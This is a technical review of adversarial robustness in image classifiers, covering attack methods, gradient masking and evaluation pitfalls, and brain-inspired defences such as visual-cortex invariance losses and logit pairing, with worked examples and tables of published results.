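# Visual-cortex invariance losses and simulated primary visual cortex as defences against adversarial examples

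## Adversarial examples, how robustness is measured, and the visual pathway these defences copy

An adversarial example is an input to which someone has made a small, deliberate change so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. In image recognition, the change is usually a faint pattern spread over a photograph. People see the same picture, but a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the changed copy. Researchers have known of this weakness in deep networks since 2013 and have trained hundreds of models to resist it. Some defences borrow from the brain. One kind adds a term to the training objective that pushes a network towards properties of the visual cortex, and another puts a simulation of the primary visual cortex in front of an otherwise ordinary network. How much these defences achieve depends heavily on how one measures robustness.

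### The worst change within a budget

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Call the image $x$, its correct label $y$, and the network $f$ with weights $\theta$. A loss function $L$ gives a high value when the network's output disagrees with the label. Su and Kempe (2023), in *Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness*, write the attacker's problem as a search for the worst nearby image:

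$$\delta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\, y\big)$$

The attacker may add any perturbation $\delta$ whose size in some norm is at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation budget. The permitted images $x+\delta$ form a ball around $x$. The attack succeeds if the network's top label for $x+\delta$ is no longer $y$.

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker limited to $\epsilon$ can change every pixel at once by up to that amount. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little.

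Ordinary image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so researchers quote L-infinity budgets as fractions of 255. At 8/255, a value of 128 may move between 120 and 136. The public leaderboard *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses 8/255 as the standard budget for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers chose these budgets so that the true label should stay the same under any permitted change.

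Some tests of brain-inspired networks use far smaller budgets. In *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) attacked their networks at 1/1020 and 1/255. The lower figure is a quarter of one grey level, which is too fine for an 8-bit image file to record, so the perturbation exists only in the decimal numbers that a program feeds to the network. They chose small budgets because larger attacks reduce the accuracy of most ordinary networks to nearly zero, which leaves no differences among them to study. The same accuracy shows much less robustness at 1/1020 than at 4/255.

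| L-infinity budget | Largest change, in levels out of 255 | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 8 | Standard for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues |
| 4/255 | 4 | Standard for ImageNet, Croce and colleagues |
| 1/255 | 1 | Stronger ImageNet tests, Dapello and colleagues |
| 1/1020 | 0.25 | Weaker ImageNet tests, Dapello and colleagues |

L2 budgets are harder to picture because they depend on the size of the image. The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Each image has 3,072 values, so an attacker who spread that budget evenly would change each value by about 2.3 levels.

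Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is infeasible for networks of useful size, so researchers run an attack and measure the share of images the network still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because the attack may miss perturbations that would fool the network. A high measured robust accuracy can therefore result from a weak attack rather than a robust network.

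### How the attacks work

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network's architecture and weights and can compute gradients, which show how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. A black-box attacker either works only from the network's outputs or trains a substitute network, attacks that, and hopes the perturbation also fools the original.

The simplest white-box method, the fast gradient sign method, computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and corrects its course. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test, with the update

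$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)\big)$$

The attack starts from a random point inside the ball. At each step it computes the gradient at the current image and shifts each value up or down by the step size $\alpha$, whichever raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from the original. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8 levels and $\alpha$ to 2 levels, with 7 steps during training and 20 for their hardest test.

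Their results show how much a robustness score depends on the attack. One network, trained to resist attack, kept 56.1% accuracy against the single-step method, 50.0% against 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% against 20 steps. Black-box attacks did much less damage. The network kept 64.2% accuracy against perturbations built on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% against those built on a copy trained only on ordinary images, just below its 87.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

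PGD can also fail outright. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced its failures mainly to the fixed step size and the usual loss function, cross-entropy. They introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that shrink the step size when progress stalls, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on the gaps between class scores. The third, FAB, looks for the nearest image on the other side of a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that needs no gradients. Because AutoAttack needs no tuning, it gives different defences a common minimum test. Croce and Hein measured lower robustness than had been published for nearly every defence they tested with it.

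A different approach drops the fixed budget and asks how small a successful perturbation can be. A minimum-norm attack looks for

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{such that } f \text{ misclassifies } x+\delta$$

and returns a distance for each image. Plotting the share of images whose distance exceeds $\epsilon$, for every $\epsilon$, gives the whole curve of robust accuracy in place of a single point on it. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, argue that single-budget rankings mislead because these curves can cross. When they varied the L-infinity budget on ImageNet, all ten models in their comparison moved by at least two places. A network that leads at a quarter of a grey level may thus trail at four levels, and only measurements across the range would reveal it.

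### Gradient masking and randomness

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial examples close to its inputs, but its gradients don't help an attacker find them. The defence then looks strong against PGD, although a better attack would break it.

It can happen by accident, and cross-entropy shows how. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities $p_i$. The gradient of the loss is

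$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so all the terms approach zero. In finite-precision arithmetic they round to exactly zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's decisions. Croce and Hein found the effect in a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% clean accuracy. Their improved PGD with cross-entropy lowered accuracy only to 79.67%, while the full ensemble lowered it to 40.22%. Dividing the logits by a constant restored the gradients.

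In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) found that seven of nine recent defences relied on masking, and they describe other causes of masking. A defence may contain a step with no usable derivative, such as rounding pixel values. It may chain together so many computations that the gradient shrinks to nothing or explodes. Or it may add randomness, so that the gradient points in a slightly different direction each time it is computed.

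Randomness matters most here, because simulated neurons are noisy. The remedy is to attack the average behaviour of the network instead of one random draw, a method called expectation over transformation. For a network with random state $t$,

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(f_t(x),y)\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(f_t(x),y)\big]$$

so an attacker can compute the gradient several times on the same image, average the results, and step in that direction. Averaging $n$ independent samples shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. Dapello and colleagues averaged 10 gradients at each PGD step, which cuts the noise to about a third; Croce and Hein used 20 for randomised defences. They also left out FAB, since it returns images lying almost exactly on a decision boundary, where a little noise is enough to undo the attack.

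Randomised networks are still hard to score. The same image may get different labels on different runs, which changes what robust accuracy means. Noisy gradients also weaken standard attacks, even after averaging. For these reasons, RobustBench excludes networks with a random component.

Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs of gradient masking: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, black-box attacks beat white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or accuracy stays above zero however large the perturbation budget. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), which considers defences that inject noise, argues that a network can show none of these signs and still appear robust because of masking.

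### Adversarial training and common corruptions

Adversarial training is the defence against which researchers compare all others. Mądry and colleagues formulated it as a min-max problem, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(f(x+\delta;\theta),y)]$. The inner step attacks each training image with PGD, and the outer step adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked image correctly. The best CIFAR-10 model now keeps 75.28% accuracy at 8/255, but training takes much more computation, because seven PGD steps add seven forward and backward passes for every batch of images. Clean accuracy also falls. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 such models with ordinary ones. Relative to ordinary models with the same or a closely related architecture,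 the average loss ranged from 3.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget to 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Training on L-infinity attacks also gives only limited resistance to perturbations under other norms. A brain-inspired defence that matched even part of this robustness would be useful if it needed less computation or lost less clean accuracy.

Adversarial robustness is easy to confuse with robustness to common corruptions, the damage that noise, blur, bad weather or image compression does without anyone aiming at the classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define it as an average over a set $C$ of corruptions:

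$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C}\big[\,P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)\big]$$

Corruption robustness is a network's average performance on images with plainly visible corruptions that do not depend on the network being tested. Adversarial robustness measures worst-case performance instead. The ImageNet-C benchmark tests corruption robustness by applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to the ImageNet validation images, and CIFAR-10-C does much the same for CIFAR-10. Many papers report corruption results as a mean corruption error, which expresses a network's errors as a percentage of those made by AlexNet, an older network. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and lower scores are better.

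Improving robustness to adversarial attacks does not reliably improve robustness to image corruptions, or the reverse. In the ImageNet comparison by Dapello and colleagues, an adversarially trained network did substantially worse than the ordinary one on corruptions, and a leading method for handling corruptions barely helped against white-box attacks. Claims that a brain-like network is "more robust" therefore need to specify which kind of robustness the experiment measured.

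### The ventral stream

An object can cast countless images on the retina, depending on its distance, position, lighting, viewing angle and background. *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human* notes that people nevertheless identify objects within about a tenth of a second. In primates this ability depends on the ventral stream, a chain of cortical areas that runs from the primary visual cortex (V1) through V2 and V4 to the inferior temporal cortex (IT).

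V1, at the back of the head, is the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. It keeps the layout of the retina, so neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring parts of the scene. Each cell responds only to light within a small patch, called its receptive field. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel discovered in the late 1950s that many V1 cells respond best to an edge or bar at a particular angle.

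Simple cells respond to an edge at a particular angle and place. They are usually modelled with a Gabor filter, a striped pattern that fades out towards its borders. The model multiplies the image patch by this pattern, adds up the result, and sets negative totals to zero. Complex cells also prefer a particular angle, but their response depends less on exactly where in the receptive field the edge falls. A standard model combines two Gabor filters whose stripes differ by a quarter of a cycle, squares both outputs and adds them. When the edge shifts a little, one output falls as the other rises, so the sum hardly changes. The first cortical stage therefore already has some tolerance to position.

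The number of electrical pulses, or spikes, that a V1 cell fires also varies when a monkey sees the same image repeatedly. The variance of the count is roughly equal to its mean, as in a Poisson process, so over short periods the variation is large relative to the response. Dapello and colleagues took the average response of V1 cells in a 25-millisecond window as 0.324 spikes, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.57. The animal can still see despite this neural stochasticity because later areas can pool the responses of many cells.

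Receptive fields grow from area to area along the stream, and the preferred features become more complex, from line segments in V1 to whole objects and faces near the end. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* describes the representation in IT as selective for an object's identity and tolerant of its position, scale, pose and background. Hernández-García, König and Kietzmann (2019) write in *Learning robust visual representations using data augmentation invariance* that changes in size, position or illumination strongly affect the early areas, while later areas respond in increasingly similar ways. A method that copies V1 therefore copies quite different properties from one that copies IT, even if both are called brain-inspired.

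### The hypothesis and its two routes

These defences are motivated by the observation that perturbations that sharply reduce a network's accuracy barely affect human observers. The network must therefore be relying on image features that human vision ignores or weights differently, an inference Dapello and colleagues draw explicitly for primates. If this inference is right, a network that processes images more like the visual cortex does should depend less on those features and so be less vulnerable, even without training on adversarial examples.

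Some perturbations strong enough to defeat a robust model also confuse people, although people do far better than networks on these images. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a test of three people on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a leading robust model got wrong under AutoAttack. Each participant's accuracy fell by at least 21% between the clean and the attacked versions. The paper estimates average human accuracy over the whole test set at 90.46%, assuming that people would correctly label the other 7,371 attacked images. This works out at roughly 64% on the 2,629 images alone.

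People and networks also face adversarial attacks under different conditions. An attacker computes a perturbation from a network's gradients and then shows the image to a person, whose brain supplied no gradients. For the person this is a black-box transfer attack, and such attacks barely reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network when they were computed on an ordinarily trained copy. Human indifference to these images is therefore weaker evidence of robustness than it first appears, and whether neurons would withstand perturbations aimed at them is a separate, disputed question. The tolerance that IT displays also differs from the tolerance that a defence needs. Moving an object across the scene changes thousands of pixels in a way that the visual system meets every day, whereas an adversarial perturbation changes each pixel very little, in a pattern optimised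 for its effect on one network. Tolerance of the first need not bring tolerance of the second, so only experiments can show whether it does.

Researchers have tried to bring networks closer to cortex in two ways. One is to add a loss during training, so that the network minimises a weighted sum

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{brain}}$$

in which $L_{\text{task}}$ rewards correct labels and $L_{\text{brain}}$ penalises departures from some property of the visual system. An invariance loss, such as the one that Hernández-García and colleagues proposed, penalises different internal responses to different views of the same image. Neural regularisation instead pulls the network's responses towards recordings from an animal's or a person's brain. In either case the extra term disappears once training ends, and what remains is an ordinary network with different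 weights, which an attacker can approach with standard PGD or AutoAttack.

The other way is to change the architecture. Dapello and colleagues replaced the first stage of a network with a fixed simulation of V1 and trained only the layers after it. The simulation has Gabor filters, simple and complex cells, and Poisson-like noise. It stays in place when the network is in use, and the noise stays on, so an attacker has to average gradients over the noise, and a careless evaluator can mistake gradient masking for robustness.

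## Losses that make a network respond alike to different views of the same image

Most image classifiers are trained with data augmentation, which shifts, rotates, stretches or brightens each picture at random and keeps its label, so that the network learns to give every copy the same answer. Because this constrains only the final answer, responses inside the network can still differ widely between copies. In the ventral stream, responses to different views of the same image become more alike from one area to the next, and Hernández-García and colleagues wrote a loss to produce the same trend in a network. The loss takes only this general trend from biology, so it needs no data from a brain, unlike losses that match recorded neural responses.

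### Data augmentation invariance

A network trains on small batches of images and adjusts its weights after each batch. With ordinary augmentation, a batch contains one altered copy of an image, and the next copy appears only in the next epoch (a full pass through the training set). The training signal does not link the two copies. Hernández-García and colleagues put $M$ copies of each image in the same batch so that the loss can compare them directly. They liken this to natural vision, where successive inputs to the visual cortex are highly correlated because they usually show the same things.

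In their 2020 workshop paper, Hernández-García and colleagues rotated images by up to 22.5 degrees, shifted them by up to a tenth of their width or height, stretched or shrank them by up to 15%, and flipped and sheared them. They also varied the contrast between half and one and a half times the original, and the brightness by up to a quarter of the full range.

The loss starts from a distance between a layer's responses to two images. Write $f^{(l)}(x)$ for the list of activations with which the $D^{(l)}$ units of layer $l$ respond to image $x$. The distance between images $x$ and $x'$ is the squared Euclidean length of the gap between their two lists, divided by the number of units:

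$$d^{(l)}(x,x')=\frac{\big\|f^{(l)}(x)-f^{(l)}(x')\big\|_2^2}{D^{(l)}}$$

The loss for that layer compares distances within images to distances across the whole batch $B$. With $S_k$ as the set of copies made from image $k$, the printed formula is

$$L_{\text{inv}}^{(l)}=\frac{\sum_k \frac{1}{|S_k|^2}\sum_{x_i,x_j\in S_k} d^{(l)}(x_i,x_j)}{\frac{1}{|B|^2}\sum_{x_i,x_j\in B} d^{(l)}(x_i,x_j)}$$

The denominator prevents the network from lowering the loss by shrinking every activation towards zero, which would make all copies of an image look alike. Shrinking the activations reduces both parts of the fraction by the same factor, so the loss doesn't change.

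For example, suppose a layer has a single unit and the batch contains two images with two views each. The unit responds to the views of image A with 1.0 and 1.2, and to those of image B with 3.0 and 3.4. The squared distance between the views of A is 0.04. The formula counts each pair in both orders and also pairs each view with itself at distance zero, so the average for A is (0.04 + 0.04)/4 = 0.02. The same steps give 0.08 for B, and the numerator is the sum, 0.10. The denominator is the average over all 16 ordered pairs in the batch, whose squared distances total 36.08, so it is 2.255. The loss is 0.10/2.255, or about 0.044. Moving the response to A's second view from 1.2 to 1.0 would lower it, and so would moving the responses to the two images further apart.

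Hernández-García and colleagues state that the loss depends neither on the batch size nor on the number of copies per image. The printed formula does depend on batch size, because its numerator sums over the images without dividing by their number. If the batch gains two images, C and D, whose views produce the same four activations, the numerator doubles to 0.20 and the denominator stays at 2.255. The loss therefore doubles to 0.089, although the network responds to each image as before.

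Dividing the numerator by the number of images fixes this and matches the text's description of an average difference. The loss in the example is then 0.022 for both batches, and it equals the share of the batch's variance that comes from differences between views of the same image. The loss still depends on $M$, though less strongly, because the pairs include each view paired with itself, at distance zero. These make up half of the pairs when $M$ is 2 but only an eighth when $M$ is 8. How the results should be read depends on whether the training code used the sum or the average. In a batch with eight views of each of 16 images, the sum gives the invariance term 16 times the weight that the average would.

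The full training objective combines the layers with the ordinary classification loss:

$$L=(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{task}}+\sum_{l}\alpha^{(l)}L_{\text{inv}}^{(l)},\qquad \sum_l \alpha^{(l)}=\alpha=0.1$$

The weights $\alpha^{(l)}$ rise exponentially, and the last layer's weight is ten times the first's. For a network with nine layers, each weight is about a third larger than the one before, from 0.0027 at the first layer to 0.027 at the last. Hernández-García and colleagues chose this pattern to imitate the ventral stream. They saw no significant effect on classification when they distributed the weights differently.

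### What the loss changed

To measure the result they used a separate invariance score. For an image $x$ and an altered copy $G(x)$, it is

$$\sigma^{(l)}(x)=1-\frac{d^{(l)}(x,G(x))}{\bar d^{(l)}(x)}$$

Here $\bar d^{(l)}(x)$ is the average distance from $x$ to all images in the test set. The score is 1 when the layer responds identically to the image and its copy, and 0 when the copy is as far from the original as an average image in the set. In the example above, where the responses to the two originals are 1.0 and 3.0, image A scores 0.98 and image B scores 0.92.

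The network was All-CNN, which has nine convolutional layers (layers that apply the same small filters across the whole image). Hernández-García and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 with and without the invariance loss, then scored all 10,000 test images under five random alterations each. For this test, they halved the ranges used in training and took only the extreme values, so every rotated copy was turned by the same amount in one direction or the other.

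The ordinarily trained network had seen such alterations throughout training, yet its layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels, and its invariance loss grew during training. When the invariance loss was added to the objective, invariance rose with depth, as intended, except at the last layer, where the loss did not fall although it had the largest weight. Hernández-García and colleagues attribute this to the classification loss, which dominates at that layer. This is a drawback for adversarial robustness, because a perturbation has to affect the last layer to succeed.

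Accuracy on unaltered test images was 92.2% with the loss and 91.5% without it, and training took about 10% longer. Hernández-García and colleagues later repeated the comparison with a wide residual network and a DenseNet, two larger and more accurate designs, and with Tiny ImageNet, a set of 64-by-64-pixel photographs in 200 classes. Invariance rose in each case. The effect on accuracy was small and went both ways:

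| Network and images | Ordinary training | With the invariance loss |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN, CIFAR-10 | 91.48% | 92.47% |
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-10 | 94.58% | 94.86% |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.88% | 93.98% |
| All-CNN, Tiny ImageNet | 51.09% | 52.57% |
| Wide residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 61.49% | 61.23% |

All of these runs used training settings that other researchers had tuned for the networks without the extra loss, which may have lowered the results slightly. But some of the gain may come from the batches rather than the loss. Botev, Bauer and De (2022) separated the two effects in *Regularising for invariance to data augmentation improves supervised learning*. On CIFAR-100, putting 16 views of each image into a batch raised accuracy from 74.1% to 75.0% without a new loss term. Adding a penalty on differences between the network's predictions for those views raised it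 to 75.9%. On ImageNet, with eight views, the same two steps raised accuracy from 78.2% to 79.3% and then to 80.1%. Their penalty applies only to the final predictions and has no biological motivation, so clean accuracy can improve without imitating the ventral stream layer by layer.

The rise of invariance with depth also does not show that the network became more like a brain, since the weights were set to favour that rise. Hernández-García and colleagues left it to later work to test whether their network predicts neural responses better. They did not run adversarial attacks on any of these networks. The "robust" representations in their title are robust to rotation, brightness and the other alterations in the training scheme.

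### Invariance in place of classification

Hernández-García and König, in *Learning representational invariance instead of categorization*, made a bolder proposal in 2019. They suspected that adversarial vulnerability comes from the classification loss itself, which rewards any feature that separates the classes, including features that people cannot perceive. They therefore proposed to drop it and train with two invariance losses at every layer:

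$$L=\sum_{l}\alpha^{(l)}L_{\text{DA}}^{(l)}+\sum_{l}\beta^{(l)}L_{\text{C}}^{(l)}$$

The first term is the data augmentation invariance loss. The second has the same form, but its numerator compares all images of the same class instead of all copies of the same image. It pushes the network to respond alike to different dogs, for example, and is the only term that uses the labels.

The paper is a pre-registered plan and contains no results. Hernández-García and König proposed white-box and black-box tests with the fast gradient sign method and PGD, and thought the method was unlikely to solve the problem completely.

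When Hernández-García later trained All-CNN this way on CIFAR-10, the network failed to learn the ten classes. Almost all the variation in its responses lay along a single dimension, and the images fell into two clusters, animals and vehicles. This resembles the split between animate and inanimate things that neuroscientists find in inferior temporal (IT) cortex. Hernández-García had not found the cause but suspected that training had got stuck in a local minimum.

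The formula suggests a simpler explanation. If every animal produces one response and every vehicle another, the distance is zero both between images of the same class and between copies of the same image. Both numerators are then zero while the denominators stay positive, so the total loss is zero, its lowest possible value. Two clusters therefore minimise the loss as well as ten would. A classification loss prevents this because it penalises a network that cannot tell a cat from a horse. A network trained with both the invariance losses and cross-entropy reached ordinary accuracy on the ten classes.

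Hernández-García ran the attacks only on a reduced problem with two classes, cars and dogs, at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, just under 8/255:

| Test | Classification loss only | Invariance losses only |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 98.9% | 98.7% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 31.5% | 88.5% |
| PGD | 7.6% | 62.0% |

This is a large difference for a network that never trained on adversarial examples. It is the only direct evidence that this family of brain-inspired invariance losses helps against attacks, but it is weak evidence. With two equally common classes, a classifier that answered "dog" to every image would score 50% under any attack, so 62.0% is modest. The published results don't include the number of PGD steps or any black-box result. PGD reduced accuracy more than the single-step method did, as is normal, but that rules out only one sign of gradient masking.

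The form of the two losses is another reason to suspect gradient masking. Both are ratios, so they don't change when all activations are multiplied by a large constant, and nothing in the objective keeps the activations small. Large activations can make the cross-entropy gradients vanish, as in the CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein examined. An attack that rescales the outputs, or one that doesn't need gradients, would show whether this happened here.

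### Why sampled views do not bound the worst case

The attack result is also surprising because training with the augmentation loss makes only the average of $d(x,G(x))$ small over randomly drawn alterations $G$. Resisting an attack requires $d(x,x+\delta)$ to be small for every perturbation $\delta$ within the budget, and a small average over one set of changes does not limit the maximum over a different set.

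A unit can be perfectly invariant to brightness and still be vulnerable to an attacker. Suppose a unit adds up half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image and subtracts the other half. Brightening the image adds the same amount to every value, so the changes cancel exactly. But an attacker who can change each value by up to 8/255 can raise every value the unit adds and lower every value it subtracts, which moves the response by 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. Random noise of the same size would typically move it by only about 1.7, because most of its effects cancel. A training scheme that added random noise to its alterations would therefore barely expose the weakness.

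The same holds for the full set of alterations. Eight continuous quantities and a flip describe every copy that the scheme of Hernández-García and colleagues can produce, so the copies of one image lie on a surface of at most eight dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. The loss makes the network's response more uniform along that surface but does not directly constrain it in the thousands of other directions in which an attacker can change the image. Invariance might still spread to some of those directions, because the layers share weights across images and positions, but the loss does not guarantee it.

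Wang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation*, make the limits of such a guarantee explicit. For a chosen set of transformations $\mathcal{A}$, and under several assumptions about them, they prove a bound of the form

$$r_{\mathcal{A}} \le \hat r+\sum_i \|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1+\phi$$

Here $r_{\mathcal{A}}$ is the error when an adversary picks the worst transformation in $\mathcal{A}$ for each image, $\hat r$ is the error on the training images, and $\phi$ shrinks as the training set grows. The image $x_i'$ is the version of $x_i$ on which the network does worst. The bound depends on the worst transformation in the set rather than a randomly drawn one, and it does not cover perturbations outside the set.

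Their experiments also show how much the extra loss adds to augmentation alone. They trained on CIFAR-10 with pairs of original and altered images and penalised the squared L2 distance between each pair's logits. They counted an image as correct only if the network classified every version of it correctly. For example, they tested rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45 and 60 degrees, but training used only 0 and 60.

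| Transformations | Measure | No augmentation | Augmentation | Augmentation and loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Worst case | 15.3% | 49.0% | 51.1% |
| | Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 81.1% | 78.1% |
| Removal of fine texture | Worst case | 38.3% | 76.5% | 79.4% |
| | Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 86.3% | 82.0% |
| Contrast and inversion | Worst case | 54.5% | 77.7% | 83.4% |
| | Clean accuracy | 88.5% | 85.2% | 86.9% |

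Most of the gain came from the altered images themselves, and the loss added between two and six points. It lowered clean accuracy in two of the three cases, whereas the loss used by Hernández-García and colleagues did not in most of their tests. However, Wang and colleagues used harsher transformations and chose the penalty's strength to maximise the worst-case score. They also found that worst-case accuracy and invariance need not go together, because a network can classify every version of an image correctly while its responses to them remain far apart.

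Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, found that ordinary augmentation with random transformations gives relatively little protection when an adversary chooses the worst rotation and shift. Training on the worst transformation works better. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) reports that networks trained with an invariance penalty on such examples match or beat networks with built-in spatial symmetries. It also reports that, under certain assumptions about the data, robustness to rotations and shifts does not reduce accuracy on clean images. Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo (2018), in *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations*, found that rotation-equivariant networks are significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks.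 All three results concern geometric changes, and the absence of a trade-off in particular need not carry over to small changes in every pixel.

### Pairing clean images with attacked ones

The obvious remedy is to put the attacker's perturbations into the pairs. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, did this with a loss on the logits $f(x)$. For a batch of $m$ images $x^{(i)}$ and their attacked versions $\tilde x^{(i)}$, made with PGD during training, they minimised

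$$J+\lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big\|f(x^{(i)})-f(\tilde x^{(i)})\big\|_2^2$$

where $J$ is the usual loss of adversarial training and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the pairing. Plain adversarial training pushes both versions towards the same label. The new term also pushes them towards the same scores for all the other classes.

Kannan and colleagues reported that on ImageNet, at a budget of 16/255, accuracy under white-box attack rose from 3.9% with their version of adversarial training to 27.9% with adversarial logit pairing. The attacks ran for at most 10 steps and were targeted, meaning they succeeded only if the network output one particular wrong class. Kannan and colleagues also tried two variants that needed less computation. Clean logit pairing penalised differences between the logits of two randomly chosen clean images, usually of different classes, and logit squeezing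 penalised large logits. Both appeared to make networks highly robust on simple image sets, although neither trained a network to recognise which changes leave an image's identity intact.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) overturned the ImageNet result in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They attacked the publicly released model with up to 1,000 steps of PGD, which reduced its accuracy to 0.6% under targeted attacks and to 0.1% when any wrong answer counted. Raising the number of steps from 20 to 100 in the original evaluation code was enough to reduce accuracy sharply. Plots of the loss around test images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, so an attack needed more gradient steps to reach an existing adversarial example. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the finding but told Engstrom and colleagues that the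 original paper's figures came from other, unreleased models.

That released model had learned its labels from clean images only, whereas Kannan and colleagues mainly recommended adding pairing to adversarial training. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) therefore tested combinations of the two in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They compared PGD at its default settings with a much stronger version that used more steps, larger steps and many random starting points (10,000 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 100 on CIFAR-10). The perturbation budget was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10.

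| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strongest | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strongest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Half adversarial examples | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Half adversarial examples, with pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
| All adversarial examples | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
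| All adversarial examples, with pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

The two variants that needed less computation had only hindered the attack, without making the network more robust. Adversarial pairing still improved robustness by two or three points when half the training images were adversarial, but slightly lowered it when all of them were. On Tiny ImageNet, another released model's accuracy under attack fell from 31.8% to 3.6%. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the small remaining gains reflected real robustness or were still due to the distorted loss surface.

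This can happen because the pairing term acts only on the perturbations that the training attack finds. A network can lower that term equally well by responding alike to every image within the perturbation budget or by shaping its loss surface so that a short attack ends up at harmless points. Clean logit pairing gives reason for caution about the cars-and-dogs experiment too, because that defence also scored about 62% under PGD on an easy problem, and a better-tuned attack removed nearly all of that accuracy.

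### When invariance goes too far

A loss that made a network's response constant over the whole permitted ball would succeed only if every image in the ball still showed the same thing. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) study cases where some images do not. In their invariance-based adversarial examples, which reverse the usual kind, a small perturbation changes what people see but not the network's answer.

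The cause is a mismatch between the norm and human perception. For an image $x$ with label $y$, let $\mathcal{O}$ be the label that people assign, and let

$$\varepsilon^*(x)=\min\{\|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x+\Delta)\ \text{is a class other than } y\}$$

be the size of the smallest perturbation that turns it into something else. If the network is constant out to a radius larger than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, it must mislabel the image that has changed class. If its constant region stops short of that radius, the network may still be fooled by larger perturbations that people would ignore. No single radius avoids both errors, because in some directions a long step leaves the object intact while in others a shorter one replaces it. Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with a photograph of a goldfinch. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 19 can put a pineapple in the bird's place, while random noise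 of the same norm leaves the bird easy to recognise.

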